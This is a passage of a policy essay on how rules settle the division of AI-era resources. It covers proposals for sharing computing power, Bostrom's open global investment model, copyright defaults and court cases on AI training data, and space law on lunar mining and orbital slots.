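*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. It quotes a passage in which the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a new training method, and another in which a practice is banned once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. It compares this unfavourably with the WTO, whose dispute procedures were supposed to produce different results from power alone. But the United States disabled the WTO's court of appeal when it no longer liked the results, so a formal procedure in Plan A might have been disabled too.

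A defender of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics, and said that mutual transparency would be an improvement even if governments then had to improvise.

Plan A also divides computing power by use. According to the same critic, it would cap private consumer use, where no record is kept of people's questions, at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The cap for use without that privacy would be 100 billion H100s, a million times as much, and governments could inspect nearly all of that computing power. The defender said Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. Another commenter doubted that governments would keep any privacy protections, since the officials implementing the plan would find it easier to leave them out.

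The two governments are nowhere near such an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover accidents such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and did not expect talks on sharing technology or on general rules for AI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips remained in dispute. None of these agreements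 divides or limits computing power, so for now the starting shares depend on what companies can buy and what Washington allows to be exported.

### Shares for anyone who can pay

Perhaps no new rule is needed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI and that people around the world be able to buy their shares. Governments would still regulate safety. He thinks the present system is already close to this, and that his proposal could be used to resist nationalisation.

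Bostrom argues that property and company law may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI, because people already understand these laws and courts already enforce them. Wide ownership of an AI company would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend its rights. A Chinese fund with shares in an American AI company would have a financial reason not to sabotage it. Bostrom's model could start at once, while a treaty or an international project, such as the revived Intelsat that Forethought proposes, might take years.

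He also claims that it is fairer than nationalisation. If the United States owned AGI, 95.8 per cent of the world's people would own none of it. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. World stock ownership has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an AGI owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96.

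The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same pattern as they own stocks in general. But founders, employees and early investors hold much of an AI company before the public can buy any. Suppose that a few thousand of them keep a fraction *s* of the shares, and that everyone else's shares follow the usual pattern, with a Gini of 0.91. The overall figure is then

**1 − (1 − s) × (1 − 0.91)**

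If insiders keep 20 per cent, this comes to 0.93, and Bostrom's model is still more equal than nationalisation. Above about 56 per cent, nationalisation is more equal, though at 60 per cent both come to 0.96 to two decimal places. Companies often sell only 10 to 20 per cent of their shares when they first list. But many early investors are pension funds or public companies with millions of shareholders, so the real figure could be above or below 56 per cent.

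Votes would be spread less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1 vote, some 10 and some 1,000, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1 share in every 100 with 1,000 votes, and the other 99 had one vote each, the founders would have 1 per cent of the profits and 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example, and ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread. He does not say how to persuade founders to give up control, and he lists greater appeal to "current AI company leadership, personnel, and investors" among his model's advantages.

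The timing of the sale also matters. Suppose an early investor bought a share for $1 and the company lists at $100. A teacher in Nairobi who buys one share at that price pays for everything investors expect the company to earn. If the company then does three times as well as expected, her $100 becomes $300, and the early investor's dollar also becomes $300. She gains only if AGI proves to be worth more than investors thought, and she could lose. A right to buy at the market price gives nobody a share in the gains already included in that price.

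Bostrom's main answer to such complaints is "compared to what?". People in poor countries would have little influence under his model, but probably even less under a secret American project or a company that sold no shares to the public. He thinks it optimistic to assume that Americans would control a nationalised AGI equally, and points out that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know his own government was building an atomic bomb. Governments would also tax AGI companies and their shareholders, and charities or national funds could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them. If AGI makes the world rich enough, even a tiny share might give its owner most of what they want. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this, partly because some people want to have more than others, and growth can't give that to everyone.

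This defends the model against two bad alternatives, but it is less convincing against ordinary share ownership combined with a public stake, in which a company that benefits from government help gives some of its shares to a fund for everyone. Such a stake would keep company law as it is and change only who holds the shares at the start. Founders and early investors would lose part of their gains, so Bostrom's concern for what incumbents will accept counts against it. In that respect he, like Forethought, accepts the present distribution of power openly and for practical reasons.

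The version of his model with a single AGI company departs further from ordinary ownership. The government might subsidise that company, impede its competitors and set aside antitrust law so that the company could buy them. In doing so, the government would choose the winner, and ordinary property rules would then protect that company.

Bostrom also wants to make it as hard as possible for any government to seize an AGI company. Governments would promise, ideally in treaties, not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could put data centres and intellectual property abroad, as oil companies do to protect themselves in unstable countries. Several foreign governments could jointly hold keys to a remote switch that would halt data centres in the United States if the US government broke its promises. These measures fit Slobodian's description of encasement. By including a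 remote switch, they go further than Heilperin's code for foreign investors.

Protection of this kind reassures foreign investors, who would otherwise have good reason to fear an American government that controls AGI. It also binds American voters. Bostrom intends his model for the years before full superintelligence and expects that governance may need fundamental change after that. But if voters later decided to tax most of the company's profits to pay everyone an income, they would have to break a treaty and overcome the company's foreign shareholders, and the governments that hold the keys could turn off its data centres.

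## What do rules on training data settle in advance?

A rule on training data determines whose permission a developer needs before copying something and whom the developer has to pay. It does not divide a limited stock, because a thousand companies can train on the same photograph and the photographer still has it, whereas two companies cannot run different jobs on the same chip at the same moment.

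No copyright law can leave open whether developers need permission to train on photographs. Suppose a statute from the 1970s bans unauthorised copying, lists some exceptions and never mentions AI. Training involves copying, so a court that applies the ban gives photographers a right to refuse, and a court that applies an exception lets developers use the pictures freely. Until a court rules, the side that can act without the other's consent gets its way. Developers could download pictures without asking anyone, much as countries with satellites could photograph countries without them. Developers built their first large models before any court had ruled.

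### Four defaults

**European Union.** Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Owners of online works must opt out in a machine-readable form. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. The European Commission is reviewing these rules, and its consultation on changes closed on 3 November 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that owners who opt out have trouble enforcing their choice, selling licences and getting paid. The options include a central register of opt-outs and a duty on developers to disclose the programs they use to collect data.

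Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work in whatever way is necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Training usually qualifies, for companies as well as universities, and owners have no general right to opt out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests, as it might if a developer copied a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

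**United States.** American courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use". They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. A developer learns whether it needed permission only after it has trained the model and been sued.

**United Kingdom.** British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining only for non-commercial research, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out rule like the EU's. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered its online survey, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3 per cent supported the government's plan, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). The respondents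 chose to take part, so these figures mostly show which side had organised. The government dropped its preference for the plan in March 2026, but in October the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking ministers what they would do instead, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

On paper, the British position is the best of the four for copyright owners. A government report concluded that developers who train in Britain without permission probably infringe copyright at several stages. But *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that the main developers tend to train abroad, and that nobody yet knows whether bringing the finished model into Britain is also an infringement. The photo agency Getty Images argued in the High Court that it was, lost, and took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.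 Lewis Silkin does not expect a ruling until 2027. Until then, a company that trains a model in Virginia and sells it in London probably owes British photographers nothing, although no British legislator voted for that result.

### A photograph worth two dollars

Suppose a photograph adds $2 to the value of a model, and finding the photographer and agreeing terms would cost $10. If the developer needs her permission, it leaves the photograph out. If she has to opt out, and she has never heard of the developer, it uses the photograph and pays her nothing. If bargaining were free, as in Coase's theorem, the default rule would affect only who paid. Here nobody bargains, so the rule also determines whether the developer uses the photograph.

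Whether this is a good result depends on how much she minds. One photographer might have accepted 50 cents. Another might want at least $3, because the model will be used to sell pictures like hers. A third possible rule lets the developer use any picture for a fixed fee of $1, of which 20 cents covers collection.

| Rule | Developer | Photographer who minds by $0.50 | Photographer who minds by $3 |
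|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed, so no use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-out, and she does nothing | +$2 | −$0.50 | −$3 |
| Use allowed for a $1 fee | +$1 | +$0.30 | −$2.20 |

Requiring permission prevents a worthwhile deal with the first photographer but protects the second. The fee suits the first but underpays the second. The second photographer would gain from opting out if she knew about the rule and opting out took less than $3 worth of her time. However, an opt-out on her own website may not cover copies of her picture elsewhere, and it does not remove the picture from a model already trained on it.

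In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules, under which nobody may take a right without its owner's consent, from liability rules, under which others may take it if they pay a price set by a court or regulator. The photographer would have a veto under a property rule and compensation under a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed argued that liability rules work better when bargaining costs too much, although the court or regulator then has to guess what the right is worth to its owner. Under an opt-out, developers have free use until the owner gives notice, and after that she has a veto.

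Australia is considering two ways to combine an opt-out with payment. *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes both, based on slides that leaked in October 2026. Either option would let developers train on online works unless the owner opts out. Under the first, developers would pay a central body or make deals with the societies that collect royalties. Under the second, they would need only a set number of deals with rights holders and would owe other creators nothing. The second would mostly benefit owners large enough to be worth a deal.

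A collecting society can also make a veto workable. If it represents a million photographers and one negotiation costs $10,000, the cost is one cent a picture. A $2 picture is then worth licensing, and the default mainly affects the price. In exchange, each photographer accepts a common price and gives up the chance to refuse a particular developer.

### The American cases

*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a 2025 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how one developer chose between these routes. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business trouble as possible. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought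 millions of printed books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was scanning the books it had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. On his reading, a developer that wants to train on a book has to buy one copy, and the author gets nothing if that copy is second-hand.

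Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each. The list is much shorter than seven million, partly because of duplicates and partly because only books with timely American copyright registration qualified. Owners filed claims for 440,490 of the works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). After lawyers' fees, which the judge cut to about $102 million, but before other expenses, roughly $3,170 remains for each claimed work. For trade and university press books, the plan that Publishers Weekly (2025) described splits the money equally between author and publisher. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but keeps its models, and it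 maintains that it did not use the two largest pirated collections to train any model it has sold.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on copies of their books from pirate libraries. Chhabria wrote that such training will probably be illegal "in most cases", because a model can flood the market with competing books and so weaken the incentive to write. But the authors had barely made this argument and offered no evidence that it applied to their own books, so he ruled for Meta.

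Meta had tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and that no organisation could license their works together. Only one publisher proposed a price. Meta gave up after confirming that a pirate library held most of the books that some of these publishers could have licensed. The $10 cost of reaching the photographer is therefore realistic, but the court record also suggests that the free alternative made Meta less willing to pay it.

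The only federal appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, favored the copyright owner. Ross, a startup, built a search engine for legal opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of each point of law in a case. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its material to a competitor, so Ross paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos, many of which used headnotes as questions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld a finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

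*Ross* may matter less to chatbot developers than it appears to. Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions, and the court distinguished it from AI that writes new text. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* identified no appeal then pending on whether generative training infringes copyright. The large group of cases against OpenAI was still before a trial judge in New York, where the US Department of Justice had argued that such training is transformative, meaning it puts the works to a new purpose. *Ross* also drew criticism from a writers' group, Authors Alliance, whose *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court had misapplied the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are hardly any other ways to express it.

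The courts also disagreed about licence fees. The plaintiffs in both California cases argued that free training had cost them the fees they could have charged. Both judges answered that this assumed authors had a right to charge those fees, which was what the court had to decide. The argument about rent control was circular in the same way. The appeals court nevertheless counted the lost market for training licences against Ross. It is not yet settled whether another court would do so in a case about a chatbot.

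### Learning and copying

Each side sees its own default as the old rule and the other side's as the exception. Developers say people have always been free to learn from what they read. Copyright covers an author's expression but not her ideas or methods, and Alsup wrote that charging people each time they read a book, remember it or draw on it "would be unthinkable". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

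Owners answer that copying without permission has always needed a justification, and that training involves so much copying that Anthropic said it could not practically estimate the number of copies. Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren, because a pupil cannot help one person produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

Both descriptions of the old law are accurate. People were free to learn from a book but not to copy it, and these rules rarely conflicted because a reader can learn without copying. Training a language model on a book, at least with current methods, requires copying it. The old law never settled which rule prevails when learning requires copying, so it provides no baseline that both sides must accept.

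Evidence about incentives would help more, but there is little yet. Meta's expert found no visible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3 appeared in 2024, but the period was short and the model was much weaker than today's. The authors' expert cited reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon, but those reports do not show how many sales human writers lost. Chhabria expected little harm to Agatha Christie and more to an unknown writer who might have become the next Christie.

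Anthropic also argued that making deals with owners would cost more than it was worth, and that developers would stop dealing with owners or stop building models. Chhabria called the claim that copyright rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous", given what developers expect to earn. Meta estimated that its revenue from generative AI over ten years would be between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion. Anthropic is probably right about works like the $2 photograph, and Chhabria about books from major publishers.

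### Who gains from each default

Large publishers do best when developers need permission, because they have catalogues worth negotiating over and lawyers to do it. Their authors may not do as well. Dr Clementine Collett of Cambridge University interviewed 19 representatives of British creative industry bodies for a report that News Anyway summarises. A few publishers are reportedly earning millions from AI deals that their authors cannot opt out of. HarperCollins reportedly asks authors first and gives them half the fee, while Bloomsbury is reportedly offering 20 per cent. On a fee of $5,000 a title, an author would get $2,500 from HarperCollins and $1,000 from Bloomsbury.

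A permission rule formally gives individual authors a veto, but few can find out whether a developer has ignored it, because developers keep the contents of their training sets confidential. For this reason, the people Collett consulted want a legal duty to disclose, and a permission rule would be more useful to a photographer in a country that had such a duty.

Rich developers can afford licences more easily than startups can, so a permission rule favours them. At the settlement's price of about $3,000 a book, half a million books would cost $1.5 billion. A startup with $50 million could license fewer than 17,000. A rule allowing free use removes this obstacle, but the advantage then goes to whoever owns the most chips, since everyone can train on the same data.

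Developers who trained early gain most if governments allow free use first and require permission later. They keep models trained on unlicensed work and can use them to generate training material for the next ones, while newcomers must pay for every book. Lawmakers can prevent this by applying the permission rule to existing models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures. The *Bartz* settlement included no comparable requirement.

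These effects are large, and some governments foresaw them. Japan's legislators openly wanted to help companies that analyse data, and British ministers openly wanted to help AI developers. The evidence of intent is weaker for the EU, whose legislators passed Article 4 more than three years before ChatGPT appeared and could hardly have chosen it for its effect on chatbots. Developers concealed which works they used, so any rule that relies on owners to enforce it favours developers.

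Developers can also pressure governments that are choosing a rule, because they can train elsewhere. An OpenAI executive said the company could not build a training centre in Australia under current law, though the deputy prime minister denied that this was an ultimatum. A country that requires permission to use training data may lose the data centres and still use models trained abroad.

### Data as property or as labour

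All four defaults start from individual works with individual owners. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that the individual is the wrong unit for governing personal data, because what a company learns from some people applies to others. Suppose 10,000 people sell an insurer their shopping and medical records, and it discovers which purchases tend to precede diabetes. It can then raise the premium of a man who shops the same way but sold no data. The sellers all agreed and got paid, but he had no say. A property right in his own records would not help him, and the sellers' property rights gave them a reason to sell. Viljoen would have democratic institutions decide which uses of data serve the public. They could allow some uses without each person's consent and prohibit others even with it.

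Her argument concerns personal data, but it also applies to novels. If half a million authors license their books, a romance writer who refuses still has to compete with the model. Refusing keeps her book out of the training set but does almost nothing about the harm Chhabria described.

Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), adds that companies' control of data already depends on law, including trade secrecy and contracts users click through. So even a country without a data statute has laws that help determine who controls data. She doubts that individual control over data can check the companies' power, and calls for democratic control instead. For a photographer who wants to know whether a developer used her work, trade secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of an ownership right.

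The weakness of both proposals is that a majority may want cheap AI more than it wants to protect photographers. An individual veto protects people who would lose the vote, and many British artists evidently prefer to keep their veto.

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economist Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and three colleagues proposed treating the production of data as work that deserves pay, with unions bargaining for the people who do it. Unions matter because of what a company can still earn if it makes no deal. Suppose a company earns 1,000 with the work of 1,000 writers and 500 without any of them, but losing any single writer costs it only 0.1, because the others write similar things. Bargaining alone, each writer gets at most half of that 0.1, so all of them together get at most 50. A union that can withdraw everyone's work bargains over 500 and gets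 250 if the split is even.

How much each person receives depends on who counts as a worker. If Meta earned its highest estimate, $1.4 trillion over ten years, and paid out a tenth, splitting the money among three billion internet users would give each less than $5 a year, while splitting it among a million professional writers would give each $14,000 a year. A union also needs something to withhold, and a permission rule lets it refuse to license its members' published work, whereas under Japan's rule it can generally hold back only what they have not yet published.

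## What has existing space law already decided?

Governments agreed on the main space treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, much as European legislators wrote their rule on data mining before there were chatbots to apply it to. The treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space and lets all of them use space freely, but it does not settle who owns what a miner digs up. Several countries have since decided for themselves that the miner owns it.

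### Free for use by all

The Outer Space Treaty (1967) has well over 100 members, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article II bars any country from appropriating the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

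Some ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight for most of the year, and nearby craters probably hold ice. Suppose country A lands first on one of these ridges and covers it with solar panels. A does not own the ridge, but it still owns the panels under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, and Article IX requires country B to consult A before doing anything likely to interfere with them. B may land nearby, and may visit after giving notice, but A's panels already occupy the sunlit ground. As long as A keeps its equipment there, it has most of what an owner would have, though it can't sell the ridge or keep it after leaving.

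Country C has the same freedom as A but can't use it because it has no rockets. It is in the same position as Patten's cricketers, who may book the field but can't raise a team. Under Article I, the use of space is supposed to benefit C too, but the treaty doesn't specify how much A owes or create a body to enforce the obligation.

In 1967 only the United States and the Soviet Union had a realistic chance of reaching the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first. A ban on territorial claims protected each of them in case it lost the race. Between those two, the ban came close to Hayek's ideal of a rule that people accept because they can't tell whom it will help. Free use of space, however, gave both a predictable advantage over everyone else. The record therefore supports the claim that the rules had unequal effects, but the evidence that they were designed to is weak, because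 a rule meant to enrich the superpowers would have let them claim land. Nobody concealed the effects either, since every government knew which countries had rockets.

### The common heritage of mankind

Many developing countries thought this left too much to whoever arrived first. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces their reaction through United Nations records. In July 1970 Argentina proposed treating the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind". The Soviet Union objected that its civil law had no concept of "heritage", so the word could have only a philosophical meaning. But the UN's space committee grew from 24 members in 1959 to about 50 by 1979, many of them newly independent, and they kept pressing for the idea until a Brazilian compromise broke the deadlock. The committee worked by consensus, so either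 superpower could have blocked the text, but both let it through and then did not join the agreement.

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, says in Article 11 that nobody may own the Moon's surface, its subsurface or natural resources "in place". Members promise to set up an international regime for mining when it "is about to become feasible". The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped to explore the Moon.

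The Moon Agreement changes who must consent to mining, without dividing the resources. As Azevedo explains, anyone may exploit a commons alone, while common heritage requires collective management. Suppose lunar ice is worth 100 a year to the one country able to mine it, but quarrels with everyone else would reduce that to 90 if it mined without an agreement. If it may mine alone, an agreement adds only 10, and splitting that gain equally leaves it with 95 and the others with 5. If it needs their consent, it gets nothing without an agreement, so an equal split gives it 50.

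The American government had co-sponsored the resolution adopting the Moon Agreement, but a campaign at home stopped it from signing. The L-5 Society, a club of about 4,000 people who wanted to build a space colony out of lunar material, hired the lobbyist Leigh Ratiner. He had represented a copper company during negotiations on seabed mining, according to Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980). United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, ran newspaper advertisements against "socializing the moon". Two senior senators warned the secretary of state that the agreement could become a "practical moratorium on private investment" and help the Soviet Union. The State Department denied this, and one official pointed out that the Soviets had held up the agreement for four years because they disliked the common heritage clause.

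At Senate hearings in July 1980, Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said his attitude to the agreement was "massive indifference". According to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), a report from Ratiner's law office, Frosch preferred to wait until mining was feasible, because nobody could yet foresee which national interests an early rule might harm. On Hayek's argument, waiting makes agreement harder, because everyone will know who the miners are by the time mining is feasible.

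Seventeen countries belong to the Moon Agreement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and neither did most of the developing countries it was supposed to help, perhaps because a promise to share the benefits of mining is worth little when none of the likely miners has made it. The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) think most of the criticism of the common heritage principle is unjustified. The wording gives them some support, since the ban on owning resources applies to those "in place", and ice in a tank no longer is. But the senators were right that the agreement would have weakened the American position. Its supporters intended that, and said openly that they wanted a larger share for poor countries.

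### Who owns what a miner digs up?

In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, transport and sell any space resource they obtain, provided they respect the country's international obligations. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* prints this law with an order that President Trump signed in April 2020. The order declares that the United States does not view space "as a global commons" and directs the secretary of state to oppose any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law, which can bind countries that never signed a treaty.

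Luxembourg, which already had a large satellite industry, followed in 2017. Article 1 of the Luxembourg government's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) reads, in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned." Only companies with a registered office in Luxembourg may apply for permission to mine. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws.

Luxembourg's government defended its law by comparing space to the sea. Nobody may own the high seas, but a crew that catches a fish there owns the fish. On this reading, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans ownership of the Moon but not of ice taken from it.

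Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews draft laws, was not persuaded, as The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* describes. The council thought space mining was more like deep-seabed mining, which an international authority controls, than fishing. It considered ownership unsettled, so a national law could not give investors the certainty the government promised. It also warned that protecting a mining site might amount to the claim of sovereignty that the treaty forbids, and it recommended deleting Article 1. Parliament kept the article and removed only the words "in accordance with international law", adding elsewhere that miners must respect Luxembourg's international obligations.

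Critics of the American law also argue, in another article in The Space Review, that governments must make companies comply with the treaty, so a company can't appropriate what its government can't. Another objection is that the law defines a space resource as any non-living resource "in situ", which could include land, according to The Space Review.

The comparison with fishing is reasonable for a tank of ice, since the Moon is still there afterwards, but it works badly for an asteroid 20 metres across. A company that processes the whole asteroid has taken a celestial body, however the law classifies it. Neither reading follows clearly from the text, which was not written with mining in mind. Until governments agree, the reading of whoever can reach the resource will prevail, just as AI developers trained their models before any court had ruled.

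These national laws have unequal effects, because they most benefit countries with rockets or the money to hire them, and their makers wanted those effects. Luxembourg announced that its law would let private operators "be confident about their rights", and it hoped to become Europe's centre for space mining. But it was open about the legal doubts. The government's explanatory statement cited scholars who disagreed with it, and the council's advice was public.

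### Safety zones

The 2020 order told the secretary of state to seek arrangements with other governments on mining. That October, eight countries signed NASA's *Artemis Accords* (2020), and more than 60 have now joined. The accords are a "political understanding", not a binding treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently the national appropriation that Article II forbids. They also agree to announce safety zones, areas where their normal work could harm someone else's or be harmed by it, and to respect one another's zones.

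The safety zones in the Artemis Accords have a good engineering reason, because the Moon has almost no air to slow the dust that a landing rocket throws up, and that dust can damage equipment far away. The zones must be temporary and allow free access under the Outer Space Treaty. But a zone with a radius of one kilometre covers 3.1 square kilometres, which might include all the useful ground on a narrow ridge. The accords don't give the first arrival title to the ridge, but they make it harder for anyone else to use it.

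The United States negotiated the Artemis Accords outside the UN, as it had with Intelsat, and Russia and China have not signed. This fits well with Krasner's argument that powerful states choose among the workable rules. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and gave notice the next year that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. There is strong evidence that the accords have unequal effects and were designed to, but the United States published its aim six months before anyone signed.

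The UN committee is working on principles of its own. A 2019 working paper at the United Nations argued that international law must regulate mining, and two years later the committee set up a working group on the subject, with Freeland as vice-chair. The group's chair circulated draft principles in 2025, and the group's mandate runs until 2027. *Space governance*, a profile of the field by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the group "slow moving". The committee now has 110 members and still decides by consensus. Although consensus looks like the most impartial voting rule, it favours the governments that have passed national laws on ownership, because those laws remain the only detailed rules as long as one member objects.

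### Slots above the equator

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. If satellites that use the same frequencies must be two degrees apart, this geostationary orbit has room for 180 of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which has 193 members, coordinates these positions and radio frequencies, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026).

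The basic rule is first come, first served. A government files a plan for a satellite, and anyone who files later must avoid interfering with it. The rule prevents interference well, but early users took the best orbital positions, just as they had earlier taken the best frequencies. By the 1970s, other countries feared that nothing would be left for them.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, signed the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the country below and not part of outer space, a term the 1967 Outer Space Treaty never defines. They also complained that the existing system let rich countries appropriate the orbit in practice.

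The argument from gravity was poor, since the whole planet, not just Ecuador, holds a satellite in place. The claim would also have done nothing for Nepal or Chad. Satellite operators never asked the equatorial countries for permission, and other governments rejected their claims, although Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country. The equatorial countries' complaint about first come, first served allocation was much better, and the ITU's members partly accepted it. In 1977 they reserved positions for television satellites for most of the world, and in 1988 they agreed to give every member at least one position for a communications satellite serving its own territory.

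This reform achieved less than it seemed to. It covered only certain frequency bands, and access to the others still depended on filing dates. A satellite that serves one poor country rarely earns back its cost, so many reserved positions stayed empty. Other operators got permission to add satellites in the same bands, and their signals made some reserved positions less useful. In 2019 the members let countries with badly degraded television positions apply for new ones ahead of everyone else, and about 40 did.

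In a talk that the Foresight Institute summarises, James Bennett, one of its directors, makes the opposite complaint, that small countries get too much. He objects to giving each country an orbital slot because small nations can then sell large amounts of bandwidth. Small countries can also profit when slots are given out first come, first served. Around 1990 Tonga filed for 16 slots, kept six after others objected, and rented some to foreign operators.

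The first-come, first-served rule clearly had unequal effects. There is little evidence that this was its purpose, because engineers had good reason to adopt it and its critics were later able to change it under a system of one vote per country. The rule's users, not its makers, concealed their intentions, as governments often filed for satellites that nobody intended to build.

### A million data centres

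The reserved positions are all in geostationary orbit. Most new satellites fly much lower, in fleets of thousands, and no country has a reserved share of the frequencies they use. In mid-2025 there were a little over 10,000 working satellites in low orbit, but proposed fleets are far larger. Rwanda filed plans for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and a Chinese institute filed plans for two fleets of 96,714 each in December 2025. A month later SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as solar-powered data centres.

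Since 2019 the ITU has required operators of large satellite fleets to meet launch deadlines or lose part of their claim. They must start using their frequencies within seven years of filing, and have a tenth of the fleet in orbit within nine years, half within 12 and all of it within 14. China would need about 19,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034 to keep its full claim. The deadlines are meant to prevent hoarding, but they also favour companies that build their own rockets, which can meet them far more easily than Rwanda can. SpaceX asked the American regulator, which sets similar deadlines, to waive them.

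Orbital data centres would also matter for any cap on computing power, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Chips on an American satellite would be under American jurisdiction alone, whereas chips in Malaysia are subject to Malaysian law as well as American export controls.

Similar questions are about to arise on the Moon. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra note that lunar communications are on the agenda of the ITU's 2027 conference. Only a few countries will have equipment on the Moon by then, but all 193 members will have a vote.

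### Does first possession pay for itself?

There is a good case for rewarding whoever reaches an asteroid first. Somebody has to pay to find out which asteroids contain valuable metal, and few will if rivals can land as soon as the results come out. The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, suggests that an asteroid might belong to whoever lands on it, much like a mining claim. Owners look after their property and can sell it to people who value it more.

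Friedman also acknowledges the drawbacks of rewarding whoever arrives first. Asteroids already exist, so nobody needs a reward for making them, and a prize for arriving first encourages people to spend money on getting there sooner. He cites the argument that American homesteaders settled land before it was worth farming, just to get title, and so wasted much of its value. Suppose the sunlit ridge is worth 100 and costs 40 to develop, and three companies are equally likely to win it. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 60, so it is worth spending up to 20 on hurrying, and together they could use up the entire gain. An auction could put most of that 60 into a public fund instead, and the winner could build when it was ready.

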